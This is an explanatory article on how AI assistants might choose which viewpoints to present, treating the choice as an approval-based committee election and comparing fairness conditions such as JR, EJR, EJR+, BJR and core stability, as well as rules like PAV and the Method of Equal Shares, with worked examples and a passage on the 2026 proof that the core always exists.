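# Choosing which viewpoints an AI presents: proportional representation, coverage and balance

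## Selecting viewpoints as an election

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about politics and morals as well as questions of fact. Where people disagree and no evidence settles the matter, an assistant can report some of the positions people hold, but rarely all of them. Viewpoint selection is the problem of choosing which positions to include. This matters because readers see only those positions, usually without learning who holds them or what the assistant left out. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, which proposes that assistants consult simulated members of the public, describes the main risk as a loss of agency, in which the model steers people towards a conclusion when it should help them reach their own.

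One approach uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective outcome. Social choice theorists have precise definitions of when a committee, elected to fill several seats at once, is fair to its voters. If people are the voters and viewpoints are the candidates, the same definitions can serve as tests of an assistant's answer.

### Why an answer leaves views out

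*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "Should we have mandatory national military service?" and mentions two considerations that people might raise, the need for defence preparedness and the opportunity cost to those who serve. A real population would add many more, including conscientious objection, the treatment of women, the price of barracks and training, the option of civilian service, and every compromise between yes and no. The full list would be longer than anyone would read in reply to a one-line question.

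Readers' attention limits how many viewpoints an AI can usefully present. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, point out that showing more statements makes room for more nuanced positions but also puts a greater burden on the reader. Kraiczy and colleagues list technical limits: response time, computing cost and the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). In their illustration, only ten people from a simulated pool of 1,000 contribute to any one answer. Faster hardware may well loosen these technical limits, but readers' attention will still be limited.

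An assistant still has to select viewpoints when it gives a short answer. A two-sentence answer that mentions one argument for conscription and one against leaves out all the others. Refusing to answer avoids the selection but leaves the user without an answer. If the designers have set no rule for the choice, the model still selects, using whatever habits it acquired in training, and nobody can inspect how it does so.

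### The parts of the election

The relevant kind of election is a committee election with approval ballots. Each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, and a voting rule then uses the ballots to fill a fixed number of seats. Each part of this election has a counterpart in viewpoint selection.

| In the election | In viewpoint selection |
|---|---|
| Voters, *n* in number | Participants: the people whose opinions count |
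| Electorate | Reference population: the group whose views the answer is meant to represent |
| Candidates | Statements: short texts that each express one viewpoint |
| Approval ballot | Approvals: a yes-or-no record of the statements that a participant agrees with or feels represented by |
| Committee | Slate: the statements that the reader gets to see |
| Seats, *k* in number | Places on the slate |

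The quota is the number of participants entitled to one place. Sharing *k* places equally among *n* participants gives a quota of *n*/*k*, so with 1,000 participants and ten places the quota is 100. The fairness conditions of voting theory protect a group only if it is large enough and its members agree on some statement, because otherwise no single text could represent them.

People can approve a statement that says almost nothing about where they stand. In *Generative Social Choice*, which Boehmer and colleagues extend, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore treat each statement as expressing a whole viewpoint, and ask how accurately and completely it captures the participant's own. They warn that if statements covered only aspects of a viewpoint, the slate would fill up with vague and inoffensive ones. Data from real online consultations give some support to this worry. In *Representation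 with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) found several comments that almost everyone approved. They dropped every comment with more than 60% approval before running their tests, because a slate containing a platitude that nearly everyone approves easily passes most tests of representation.

Under any definition, the analogy with elections is also limited because an elected committee makes decisions that bind its voters, while a slate of viewpoints binds nobody. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that computed pictures of public opinion should serve as guides, and they call it dangerously misguided to let such pictures settle binding decisions. The person reading the slate may not even belong to the group it represents. So one familiar argument for proportional elections, that people deserve a share in making the rules they live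 under, does not by itself justify a proportional slate. It needs another justification, perhaps that it gives the reader an accurate picture of what people think.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers arrived at this mapping by studying software for public consultation, in particular two platforms called Polis and Remesh.

Polis is an open-source web application whose development began in 2012. An organiser writes a prompt and may add a few comments to get things started. Participants submit short comments of their own and vote on other people's, which appear one at a time in a partly random order, by clicking agree, disagree or pass. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain what happens to the votes. They go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment, where an agreement counts +1, a disagreement −1 and a pass 0. The software fills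 each gap with the average vote on that comment, places the participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted, and sorts them into between two and five opinion groups. It then looks for comments that set each group apart. For a group *g* and a comment *c*, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as

P(*g*, *c*) = (1 + number in *g* who agreed with *c*) / (2 + number in *g* who voted on *c*).

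The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted. Dividing this estimate by the same estimate for everyone outside the group measures how strongly the comment represents the group. Representation on Polis therefore depends entirely on who voted for what, not on the text of the comments. Small and colleagues remark that the method would work just as well on pictures or sound recordings.

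The first large national trial took place in Taiwan in 2015 and concerned the regulation of the ride-hailing company Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 comments. The organisers removed unclear, irrelevant and redundant comments, as well as anyone who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 98 comments and 1,238 participants. These participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against, but both favoured compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Later conversations grew much larger, and the biggest in The Computational Democracy Project's *Featured Case Studies* drew 33,547 participants in 2018, when the German political movement Aufstehen used Polis to work out its platform.

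Remesh is a similar commercial system. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants answer an open question in their own words, then judge other people's answers by agreeing or disagreeing with single answers and by picking the better of two. A session typically has about ten such questions and takes 15 minutes to an hour. The United Nations has run more than 60 of these dialogues in its peacebuilding work, in places including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti, and has used them to support ceasefire negotiations in Libya.

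Ballots on both platforms are mostly empty. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, an earlier account of Remesh, notes that once hundreds or thousands of people take part, each can vote on only a small fraction of the answers. Halpern and colleagues count 197 comments in the Taiwanese Uber discussion, of which the average participant voted on 10.57, or roughly 5%. Remesh infers the missing votes from the ones it has, so a good part of each ballot is predicted. The accuracy of these predictions is reportedly 75 to 80%, according to Revel and Pénigaud.

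*'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023) describes the pattern common to the two platforms as responding, evaluating and distilling. If 5,000 residents of a city are asked to name the most important challenge facing its schools, they respond by writing answers and evaluate by voting on one another's. Distilling reduces the thousands of answers to the few that officials will read.

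Halpern and colleagues observed that distilling, so described, is a committee election, because choosing a handful of comments from agree and disagree votes is formally the same task as filling *k* seats from approval ballots. Polis's main list shows the comments with the most support among those who saw them, which corresponds to the simplest voting rule, electing the *k* candidates with the most approvals. The list also has that rule's well-known defect. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, every comment on the list comes from the 51%'s set. The developers of Polis had noticed this and meant their opinion groups as a remedy, but Halpern and colleagues object that the groups provide no guarantee about who is represented. They designed a voting method that does provide one, even when most votes are missing.

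Translating Polis votes into approval ballots loses some information. Polis distinguishes disagreeing from passing, but an approval ballot records both as the absence of approval. The count is the same whether 40 people detest a statement or are indifferent to it, which matters on questions where people detest each other's answers.

### What changes when an assistant answers

People vote on a consultation platform, but an assistant has only one user, who expects a reply within seconds. The approvals must therefore come from surveys and votes collected earlier or from predictions of what people would say. *For Questions of Ought* uses predictions. The model picks a reference population to suit the question, puts the question to simulations of its members, and tells the user whom it consulted. Each simulation is a language model that answers as a particular person would. Picking the population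 is itself a substantial decision. The organisers in Taiwan invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook for a wider public, and their results describe the people who came. For the question about military service, an assistant could consult all adults in the user's country or only those young enough to be called up, and the two groups might well produce different slates.

The candidates change too. Polis can select only from submitted comments, whereas a language model can write new statements, such as a compromise that nobody had proposed. Fish and colleagues therefore count every possible statement on the topic as a candidate. This means the model must predict who would agree with newly written statements.

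Finally, the user gets prose and never sees the slate itself. Kraiczy and colleagues address only whom to consult and leave the writing of the final answer to future work. Five statements of equal standing can turn into a paragraph with four sentences on one of them and half a clause on another, so a guarantee about the slate does not extend to the paragraph. Boehmer and colleagues solve part of this problem by counting each statement's length toward a fixed limit, for instance 100 words for the whole slate. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each opinion, both of the same length, gives the two opinions equal space, which they say "can be seen as highly misleading". Under their preferred standard, the majority opinion would fill nine tenths of the available words.

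### A running example

A small invented case makes the rules and standards easier to compare. It has 100 participants and a slate of five statements, as in a trial that Fish and colleagues ran on abortion policy in the United States. The quota is therefore 20. The participants form three groups, and each participant approves every statement from their own group and no others. Each group has at least five statements.

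| Group | Participants | Approves | Size in quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | only A-statements | 3 |
| B | 22 | only B-statements | 1.1 |
| C | 18 | only C-statements | 0.9 |

Real opinions overlap more than this, as the agreement on insurance in Taiwan shows, but separating the groups cleanly makes each rule's effect easy to see. B is just above the quota and C is just below it. Together they have 40 members, enough for two places, but they approve no statement in common and so cannot make a joint claim. The outcome also depends on the length of the slate. With six places the quota would drop to 16⅔ and C would meet it, while with four it would rise to 25 and B would fall short.

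Suppose the assistant shows the five statements with the most approvals. Every A-statement has 60 approvals, every B-statement 22 and every C-statement 18, so all five places go to A. Each member of A then approves every statement on the slate, and the other 40 participants approve none. Measured by total approvals, this is the best slate available. It collects 300, and replacing one A-statement with a B-statement would cut the total to 262. Because the rule maximises only that total, a fifth approved statement for someone who already has four counts as much as a first for someone who has none. Even if the groups had 34, 33 and 33 members, A would still take every place.

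Three other standards could replace this rule. A proportional slate gives groups places according to their size, so every group that fills a quota and agrees on a statement is represented. Full coverage requires the answer to include every distinct reasonable viewpoint, however few people hold it. Balance between sides means treating the opposing positions in a dispute at equal depth, whatever their support. These standards can treat the same group differently, as with the 18 members of C. They are two people short of a quota, so proportionality doesn't guarantee them a place. Coverage gives them one if their view is reasonable, and balance gives their view equal depth if the assistant counts them as a side.

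## The case for proportional slates

Supporters of proportional slates hold, as Boehmer and colleagues roughly put it, that x% of the slate should represent x% of the people. For an assistant, whose slate binds nobody, the best argument for this is that it gives readers a more accurate picture of public opinion. Someone who reads five opinions on conscription without any figures can judge how common each one is only from the list. If an opinion that 60% of people hold takes up one of the five places, that reader may well underestimate its support.

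Proportionality also treats participants equally. Each of the *n* participants has a claim to *k*/*n* of a place, whatever their views, so nobody has to decide which opinions deserve space or list the parties or camps beforehand. The conditions below protect every large enough group that agrees on something, including groups that no pollster has identified.

A popular position may also need more than one statement. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) argue that an assembly may need several members who hold a popular position, partly to reflect its popularity and partly because different members bring out different aspects of it. For example, some supporters of conscription care about defence, while others want to bring together young people from different backgrounds. A single statement would have to blur these two reasons.

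Almost everyone agrees on what proportionality requires when candidates belong to parties and each voter approves exactly one party's candidates. No party should get fewer seats than its lower quota, which is its exact proportional share with any fraction dropped. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, call this a widely accepted "ground-truth". For example, with ten seats, a party with 31% of the voters should get at least three. In the running example, which has this form, the 60 A-participants are owed three places, the 22 B-participants one, and the 18 C-participants none, which leaves the fifth place open. Real ballots overlap, so researchers have looked for conditions that give the same answer in the party case and still make sense when there are no parties.

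### From one place to several

Aziz and colleagues introduced justified representation (JR), which uses the quota to test a slate. A slate fails JR if at least *n*/*k* participants all approve the same statement but none of them approves any statement on the slate.

In the running example, a slate of five A-statements fails JR, because the 22 B-participants exceed the quota of 20, agree with one another and approve nothing on it. Any slate with at least one A-statement and one B-statement passes, even one with one A, one B and three C, where the 18 C-participants have three places and the 60 A-participants have one. This is possible because, once a slate includes one statement a participant approves, adding more of them makes no difference under JR. Aziz and colleagues give a starker case with 100 voters and three seats. One voter approves only *c*, another approves only *d*, and the other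 98 approve *a* and *b*. A committee of *a*, *c* and *d* satisfies JR, although *c* and *d* are each approved by only one voter.

Extended justified representation (EJR), from the same paper, strengthens the requirement for larger groups. For any group of at least ℓ·*n*/*k* participants who agree on at least ℓ statements, some member *i* must approve at least ℓ statements on the slate, so that |*A*ᵢ ∩ *W*| ≥ ℓ. With ℓ = 1 this is JR. The 60 A-participants make up three quotas and agree on more than three statements, so at least one of them must approve at least three statements on the slate. On the slate of one A, one B and three C, each of them approves only one, so that slate fails EJR.

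Aziz and colleagues could not extend the promise from "some member" of a group to every member, because some ballots make that impossible even for ℓ = 1. Suppose there are 12 participants, three places and four statements, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. For each statement, two participants approve only that one. The other four participants approve one pair each: *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, *c* and *d*, and *d* and *a*. Every statement then has four supporters, exactly one quota, and satisfying every member of all four groups would take four places.

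The guarantee to one member also protects many others, because it applies to any large part of the group as well. Consider 60 participants who agree on three statements but whose ballots otherwise differ, again with a quota of 20. EJR guarantees that one of them approves at least three statements on the slate. The remaining 59 make up more than two quotas, so one of them must approve at least two, and the same reasoning applies until fewer than 40 remain. One person therefore has at least three approved statements, 20 others have at least two, and another 20, by the same argument, have at least one. The lowest possible average is just over one approved statement per member.

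Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and others thought it odd to judge a group's representation by its best-served member. Their paper *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) proposes a weaker condition of the same name (PJR). For the same groups as EJR, it requires only that the slate contain at least ℓ statements that each have a supporter in the group, not necessarily the same one. Formally, |*W* ∩ ⋃*A*ᵢ| ≥ ℓ, where the union runs over the group's members.

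Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues prefer PJR because of an example with eight voters and four seats, so a quota is two voters. Voters 1 to 4 each approve a single candidate, *c*₁ to *c*₄ respectively. Voters 5 to 8 each approve one of the same four candidates, in the same order, plus both *c*₅ and *c*₆. The committee *c*₁ to *c*₄ gives every voter a representative and every representative exactly two voters, which Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues call perfect representation. This committee fails EJR because voters 5 to 8 form two quotas and agree on *c*₅ and *c*₆, but have only one representative each. Since no other committee covers voters 1 to 4, every committee that satisfies EJR leaves at least one of them without a representative. The perfect committee does satisfy PJR, but PJR is a weaker guarantee. In the group of 60 described above, it ensures only that 41 people have one approved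 statement each, and the other 19 may have none.

### Groups that almost agree

Critics object that all these conditions are too weak. EJR and PJR guarantee a large group several places only if its members approve the same several statements, and Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, cite experiments in which such groups were uncommon. For the kinds of ballots in those experiments, a randomly chosen committee had a non-negligible chance of satisfying both conditions, so satisfying them is poor evidence that a slate is fair.

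An example shows the weakness. Suppose the quota is 20 and 40 participants all approve a statement *c* that the slate omits. Thirty-nine of them approve just one statement on the slate, *s*, and the fortieth approves none. The 40 agree only on *c*, so EJR entitles them to one place, which *s* provides. If the fortieth participant then also approves *s*, all 40 agree on two statements and are entitled to two places. The slate still gives them only one, so it becomes unfair by EJR's definition because one more person approves a statement on it.

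Brill and Peters drop the requirement that a group agree on ℓ statements. A slate fails their condition, EJR+, if some statement *c* is missing from it, at least ℓ·*n*/*k* participants approve *c*, and each of those participants approves fewer than ℓ statements on the slate. Under EJR+, the 40 participants have a valid complaint about *c* both before and after the change of mind. In the running example, the same slates satisfy EJR and EJR+ because the members of each group have identical ballots.

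Dong and Peters argue from principle for this stricter approach. They call a definition of proportionality monotonic if a proportional slate stays proportional when statements on it gain approvals. EJR and PJR lack this property, as the case of the 40 participants shows. Dong and Peters prove that any monotonic definition that respects the lower quota and meets two mild technical conditions must be at least as strict as PJR+. PJR+ alters PJR in the same way that EJR+ alters EJR. The two conditions require a slate to stay proportional when unselected statements are removed, and when a participant withdraws all their approvals of statements outside the slate. With one more axiom, they prove the same for EJR+. Anyone who accepts the baseline for parties therefore has little reason to settle for plain PJR.

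EJR+ is also easier to check than EJR or PJR. Checking either of those is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every set of ballots. To check EJR+, a checker takes each missing statement and each ℓ from 1 to *k*, counts the statement's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ statements on the slate, and compares the count with ℓ quotas. Outside auditors who had the approvals could therefore test an assistant's slate for EJR+ quickly, even without knowing how the assistant chose it.

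Critics who want an even stronger guarantee can ask for core stability, which means that no group could use its share of the places to propose statements that every member prefers to the slate. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proves that such a slate always exists.

### Two rules worked by hand

A condition sorts slates into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a voting rule picks one. Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, picks the slate with the highest score

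Σᵢ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/|*A*ᵢ ∩ *W*|).

A participant's first approved statement adds 1 to the score, the second adds 1/2, and so on. In the running example, successive A-statements add 60, 30, 20 and 15 points, successive B-statements add 22 and 11, and successive C-statements add 18 and 9. The five largest of these numbers are 60, 30, 22, 20 and 18. They sum to 150 and give a slate of three A-statements, one B-statement and one C-statement. The table compares this slate with some alternatives.

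| Slate | JR | PJR, EJR and EJR+ | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 A | fails | fails | 137 |
| 1 A, 1 B, 3 C | passes | fails | 115 |
| 3 A, 2 B | passes | passes | 143 |
| 4 A, 1 B | passes | passes | 147 |
| 3 A, 1 B, 1 C | passes | passes | 150 |

Group C gets the fifth place because its first statement adds 18 points, while a fourth statement for group A would add only 15. None of the conditions guarantees C that place, but all of them allow it.

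PAV always satisfies EJR, and Brill and Peters noticed that the original proof by Aziz and colleagues also covers EJR+. Suppose the top-scoring slate failed EJR+. Some missing statement *c* would then have at least ℓ·*n*/*k* supporters who each approve fewer than ℓ statements on the slate. Adding *c* would gain at least 1/ℓ points from each of them, or at least *n*/*k* in total. A participant who approves *j* statements on the slate would lose 1/*j* points if any one of them were removed, so that participant's possible losses sum to 1. Across all participants they sum to at most *n*, so at least one of the *k* statements can be removed with a loss of at most *n*/*k*. Swapping it for *c* raises the score if the gain exceeds the loss. If the two are equal, a more careful choice of which statement to drop raises the score, so in either case the original slate did not have the top score.

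Aziz and colleagues show that only the weights 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both JR and EJR. If later statements counted for more, large groups could crowd out a group that fills a quota, violating JR, and if they counted for less, large groups would get fewer places than EJR guarantees.

Finding the best slate under PAV is NP-hard, so it can take too much computation when there are many statements. The Method of Equal Shares also satisfies EJR+ and runs quickly. It gives each participant a budget of *k*/*n*, which is 0.05 in the running example, and sets the price of every statement at 1. A statement's supporters split the price equally, except that anyone who can't cover a full share pays whatever they have left. At each step, the rule buys the statement with the lowest full share.

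An A-statement costs each of its 60 supporters 1/60, or about 0.017. Group A spends its whole budget of 3.00 on three of them. The 22 members of B have 1.10 in total, so they buy one statement, at about 0.045 per member, and have 0.10 left. The 18 members of C have only 0.90 in total and cannot buy any. The slate therefore has three A-statements and one B-statement, with one place unfilled. B and C together have exactly 1.00 left, the price of a statement, but they approve no statement in common.

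Designers who want a full slate need a rule for filling the empty place. If they give it to the group that came closest to qualifying for a statement, C gets it and the slate matches PAV's. If they give it to the remaining statement with the most approvals, A gets a fourth. Both slates satisfy EJR+, so designers can use either rule.

### One statement for each participant

PAV and EJR+ both depend on how many statements a participant approves. This makes sense for a parliament, where each extra ally is an extra vote, but less sense for opinions. Fish and colleagues treat each statement as a whole viewpoint. They want every participant to have one statement that captures their view well, and they don't accept several loosely fitting statements as a substitute.

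A slate satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) if every participant can be assigned to one of its statements so that each statement receives *n*/*k* participants, rounded up or down, and no group has a justified complaint. A group has a justified complaint if it contains at least *n*/*k* participants who all rate the same statement at a level θ or higher but each rate their own assigned statement below θ. Ratings can be graded, and plain approvals are the special case in which the only ratings are 1 and 0.

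The equal assignments fix the fault in JR. On the slate of one A, one B and three C, the A-statement has room for only 20 of its 60 supporters. The other 40 have a complaint because they are assigned to statements they reject. On PAV's slate, the three A-statements get 20 members of A each, the B-statement gets 20 members of B, and the C-statement gets all 18 members of C plus the two left over from B. Only those two are badly matched, far fewer than a quota. A reader can then treat each of the five statements as representing about a fifth of the participants.

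Boehmer and colleagues apply the same idea to slates with a word limit. In their example, nine people think X and one thinks not-X. If the limit is 100 words, each person's share is ten. A slate with one ten-word statement for each side passes the word-count version of JR, even though the equal space is misleading, because everyone has a statement they fully endorse. It fails the balanced version, where a ten-word statement can represent only one person, because eight of the nine supporters of X are left without a statement. The slate passes only if the text for X runs to 90 words.

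Extra length is a clumsy way to report a number, though. If the nine hold exactly the same view, 90 words on it may tell the reader little more than ten would, and saying that nine people in ten think X would correct the false impression in fewer words. The longer text is justified when the nine have different reasons for holding it.

EJR can also favour vague statements over specific ones. Fish and colleagues show this with an example of two participants and a slate of two statements. Each participant has a tailor-made statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate two more general statements 2. When ratings are graded, EJR adds up each participant's ratings of the statements on the slate. The general statements total 4 for each participant and the tailor-made pair totals only 3, so EJR rules out the tailor-made pair. BJR accepts only that pair.

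The same conflict arises with plain approvals. Suppose the 60 members of A split into three blocks of 20. Each block has its own detailed statement, A₁, A₂ or A₃, and the only other A-statement is a general one, A₀, which all 60 approve. A slate of A₁, A₂, A₃, one B and one C looks ideal and satisfies BJR. It violates EJR+ because it omits A₀, which three quotas of people approve, and none of those people approves three statements on the slate. A slate of A₀, one B and three C satisfies EJR+, though it gives 60% of the participants a single general statement. That slate violates BJR, since A₀ can represent only 20 of its 60 supporters. Fish and colleagues allow a slate to repeat a statement, so the other 40 could demand a second copy. PAV would choose A₀, one of the detailed A-statements, two B and one C, which gives the 60 members of A no more places than the 22 members of B.

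The right condition therefore depends on what each statement contains. BJR is better if every statement sets out a complete position on conscription, including who serves, for how long and with what exemptions, because a participant needs only one that matches their view. EJR+ is better if the statements are separate considerations, such as the cost of barracks or the claims of conscientious objectors, because one person can approve many of them without contradiction, which gives large groups a claim to several places.

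BJR can underrepresent large groups even when the statements are complete positions. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people and four places, so the quota is 1.5 people. Three people approve both α and α′, and two of those three also approve a narrower statement, α⁻. The other three people approve one statement each, β, γ and δ. The slate of α⁻, β, γ and δ satisfies BJR because it leaves only one person badly matched, which is less than a quota. The three people who approve α and α′ are half the participants, but they get only one of the four places, while PJR would give them two.

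Boehmer and colleagues suggest that designers may not have to choose between the two approaches. When a slate has a word limit, two statements can be joined into one longer one. If everyone values the joined text at least as much as the two parts added together, the word-count version of BJR implies a form of EJR. That assumption is strong, because on a rating scale from 1 to 6, no text can be worth as much as two statements that a participant rates at 4 each.

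## The stronger demand that no group can object

EJR and EJR+ protect people who approve the same statements, but looser coalitions can also have a complaint. People who support conscription for defence and people who support it to bring young people together may agree on only some statements, yet both might prefer a different slate. Under core stability, such a coalition can object if every member prefers its proposal to the chosen slate and the proposal needs no more places than the coalition's proportional share.

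A participant prefers a set *T* to the slate *W* if they approve more statements in *T* than in *W*. The slate is core-stable if, for every set *T* of statements,

|{*i* : |*A*ᵢ ∩ *T*| > |*A*ᵢ ∩ *W*|}| < |*T*| · *n*/*k*.

The left side counts the people who prefer *T*, and the right side is the size a group needs to be entitled to |*T*| places. If the inequality fails, the people who prefer *T* form a blocking coalition. The core is the set of all core-stable slates, so an empty core means that for every possible slate, some group can object.

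EJR rules out only objections in which every member of the group approves everything in *T*. Core stability drops that restriction, so a core-stable slate always satisfies EJR, and with it PJR and JR. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) places core stability at the top of the hierarchy of conditions that Aziz and colleagues defined.

A coalition's objection counts only if every member would gain. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) point out in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* that if it were enough for one member to gain and none to lose, some elections would have no acceptable slate. For example, suppose a slate has two places and four participants each approve only their own statement. Any slate leaves at least two participants without a statement they approve. Those two could object by proposing one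 of their own statements, since one would gain and the other would lose nothing.

### A slate that half the participants can block

*The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) gives an example with four participants and eight places. Each participant could stand for a quarter of a larger population.

| Participant | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ |
| 2 | *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₄ |
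| 3 and 4 | *c*₅ to *c*₁₀ |

Suppose the slate consists of *c*₁, *c*₂ and the six statements *c*₅ to *c*₁₀. Participants 1 and 2 are half the population, so they are entitled to four of the eight places. They can block the slate by proposing *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ and *c*₄, because each of them would then approve three statements instead of two.

The slate satisfies EJR, because the two participants agree only on *c*₁ and *c*₂, and it contains both. Replacing *c*₁₀ with *c*₃ makes it core-stable. Participant 1 then sees every statement they approve and has nothing to gain. Participant 2 already has two approved statements and can claim only two places alone, so they cannot do better either. In the running example, by contrast, a slate is core-stable exactly when it satisfies EJR, because nobody approves statements from more than one group.

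Even a core-stable slate can look unfair. Peters, Pierczyński and colleagues argue in *Market-Based Explanations of Collective Decisions* that the core only rules out certain bad outcomes. Peters gives an example with participants 1 and 2 as above, a third who approves *c*₅, *c*₆ and *c*₇, and six places. The slate of *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₅, *c*₆ and *c*₇ includes only three of the four statements that the first two participants approve between them, although they are two thirds of the population. They cannot object, because the slate already has everything participant 1 wants, so participant 1 will not join a coalition. The largest group can even take every place if each of the others falls short of a quota.

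### Ten years of partial answers

Aziz and colleagues defined the core for approval ballots in 2016 and found that none of the rules they studied always picked a core-stable slate. They left open whether such a slate always exists. As of 2025, according to Peters, the only general result covered slates of up to three statements. A 2020 result showed that any rule that judges a slate only by how many approved statements each participant gets, as PAV does, must sometimes pick a slate outside the core.

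Peters found that every slate PAV picks is nevertheless in the core for *k* up to 7. For *k* = 8, PAV can pick the blocked slate above, but that slate ties with the repaired one, and Peters proved that at least one of the tied slates is always in the core.

His proof for *k* up to 7 starts from a slate *W* with the highest PAV score and a rival set *T* that a share *s* of the participants prefers. It considers every swap that replaces a statement found only in *W* with one found only in *T*, and adds up the resulting changes in the average score per participant. No swap can raise the score, so the sum is at most zero. For a participant who does not prefer *T*, the changes add up to at least −*d*, where *d* is the number of statements in *T* that *W* lacks. For one who does prefer it, they add up to more than (*k*/|*T*| − 1)*d*, which a computer confirmed by trying every possible combination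 of counts. The overall sum can be at most zero only if *s* < |*T*|/*k*, so too few people prefer *T* to block *W*.

The argument fails with nine places. In Peters's example, six people approve *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, another six approve *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₄, and 15 approve the same seven other statements. The first 12 people are entitled to four places, but PAV shows only two statements that they approve. Adding *c*₃ or *c*₄ would give six of them a third approved statement and add 6/3 = 2 points to the score. The seventh statement for the 15 adds 15/7, which is slightly more.

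Berker and colleagues searched for the ballots on which the core comes closest to being empty, without assuming a voting rule. In every case they could compute, all with seven statements or fewer, there was a slate for which every objection fell short of the support it needed by at least 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the participants. In May 2026 Becker and colleagues proved that some slate is always in the core for elections with up to seven different ballots, and in September they proved it for all elections.

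An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session with the three researchers. They first asked for a slate that was only approximately in the core, and Astra reached an approximation factor of about 2.065. They then repeatedly prompted it to improve the bound and try other scoring functions, which led to the new rule. The researchers proposed aiming for a condition stronger than the core, checked the argument and rewrote it for human readers. The theorem has also passed a computer check in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

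The research group Epoch AI had listed the question among its open problems for testing AI models, asking for an election with an empty core. The theorem shows that no such election exists. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* now lists the problem as solved by humans and AI together. Peters told the group that he doubted his team would have found the proof without Astra, but also that Astra did not seem able to solve the problem from a simple prompt.

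### Payments that rule out every objection

The proof establishes a stronger condition called core+, which also forbids fractional objections. In a fractional objection, participants may commit only part of their entitlement to a coalition, and the coalition may propose part of a statement. Write *y*ᵢ for the fraction that participant *i* commits and *z*_c for the amount of statement *c* in the proposal. The coalition can afford the proposal if Σ *y*ᵢ ≥ (*n*/*k*) Σ *z*_c. Every participant must also satisfy

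Σ *z*_c (over approved *c* not in *W*) + Σ min(*y*ᵢ, *z*_c) (over approved *c* in *W*) ≥ (|*A*ᵢ ∩ *W*| + 1) *y*ᵢ.

People must gain at least as much as the fraction they commit. If all the fractions are 0 or 1, this is an ordinary objection.

An example shows why the stronger condition is useful. There are 100 participants and five places, so the quota is 20. Forty people approve a statement *c* that the slate omits. Twenty of them also approve *s*₁ and the other 20 approve *s*₂, both of which are on the slate. The remaining 60 approve only the slate's other three statements. The slate is in the core because the 40 can claim two places, but proposing *c* and *s*₁ would help only half of them. Yet replacing *s*₂ with *c* would help 20 people and harm nobody.

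This slate fails Core+. If each of the 40 commits half their entitlement, the coalition counts as 20 whole participants, which is enough to claim *c*. Each member gives up half of the one approved statement they had and gains all of *c*, so they end up with one and a half, a gain of exactly the half they committed.

Becker and colleagues show that a slate satisfies core+ exactly when a certain system of payments exists. Each participant has one unit of money. They can spend it on statements they approve on the slate, and they keep the rest as a reserve. The payments must meet four conditions:

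1. Each participant's payments and reserve add up to 1.
2. Nobody pays more for any statement than they keep in reserve.
3. For each statement missing from the slate, the reserves of its supporters total less than *n*/*k*.
4. No statement on the slate receives more than *n*/*k* in total.

To see why such payments rule out ordinary objections, suppose a coalition *S* proposes a set *T* with |*S*| ≥ |*T*| · *n*/*k*, and each member pays for the statements they approve in *T*. They pay the same as before for a statement already on the slate, and their whole reserve for a new one. Since every member prefers *T*, each gains at least one more approved statement than they lose. By condition 2, a member's reserve is at least as large as any of their earlier payments, so the reserves they pay for new statements cover their payments for the lost ones, with at least one reserve left over. By condition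 1, each member therefore pays at least 1, and the coalition pays at least |*S*|.

The same money can also be added up by statement. Each statement in *T* that is already on the slate receives at most *n*/*k*, by condition 4, and each new one receives less than *n*/*k*, by condition 3. At least one statement in *T* must be new, so the total is less than |*T*| · *n*/*k*, which is at most |*S*|. The coalition would have to pay both at least |*S*| and less than |*S*|, so the objection cannot exist.

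### From PAV to the harmonic entropy rule

PAV comes close to providing such payments. Suppose each participant splits their money evenly between their reserve and the statements they approve on the slate. Someone who approves two statements on the slate then pays a third of their money for each and keeps a third. The first two conditions hold automatically. The third holds because adding a missing statement would raise the PAV score by exactly the total of its supporters' reserves. If that total reached a full quota, swapping the statement for one on the slate would raise the score, by the same argument that shows PAV satisfies EJR+.

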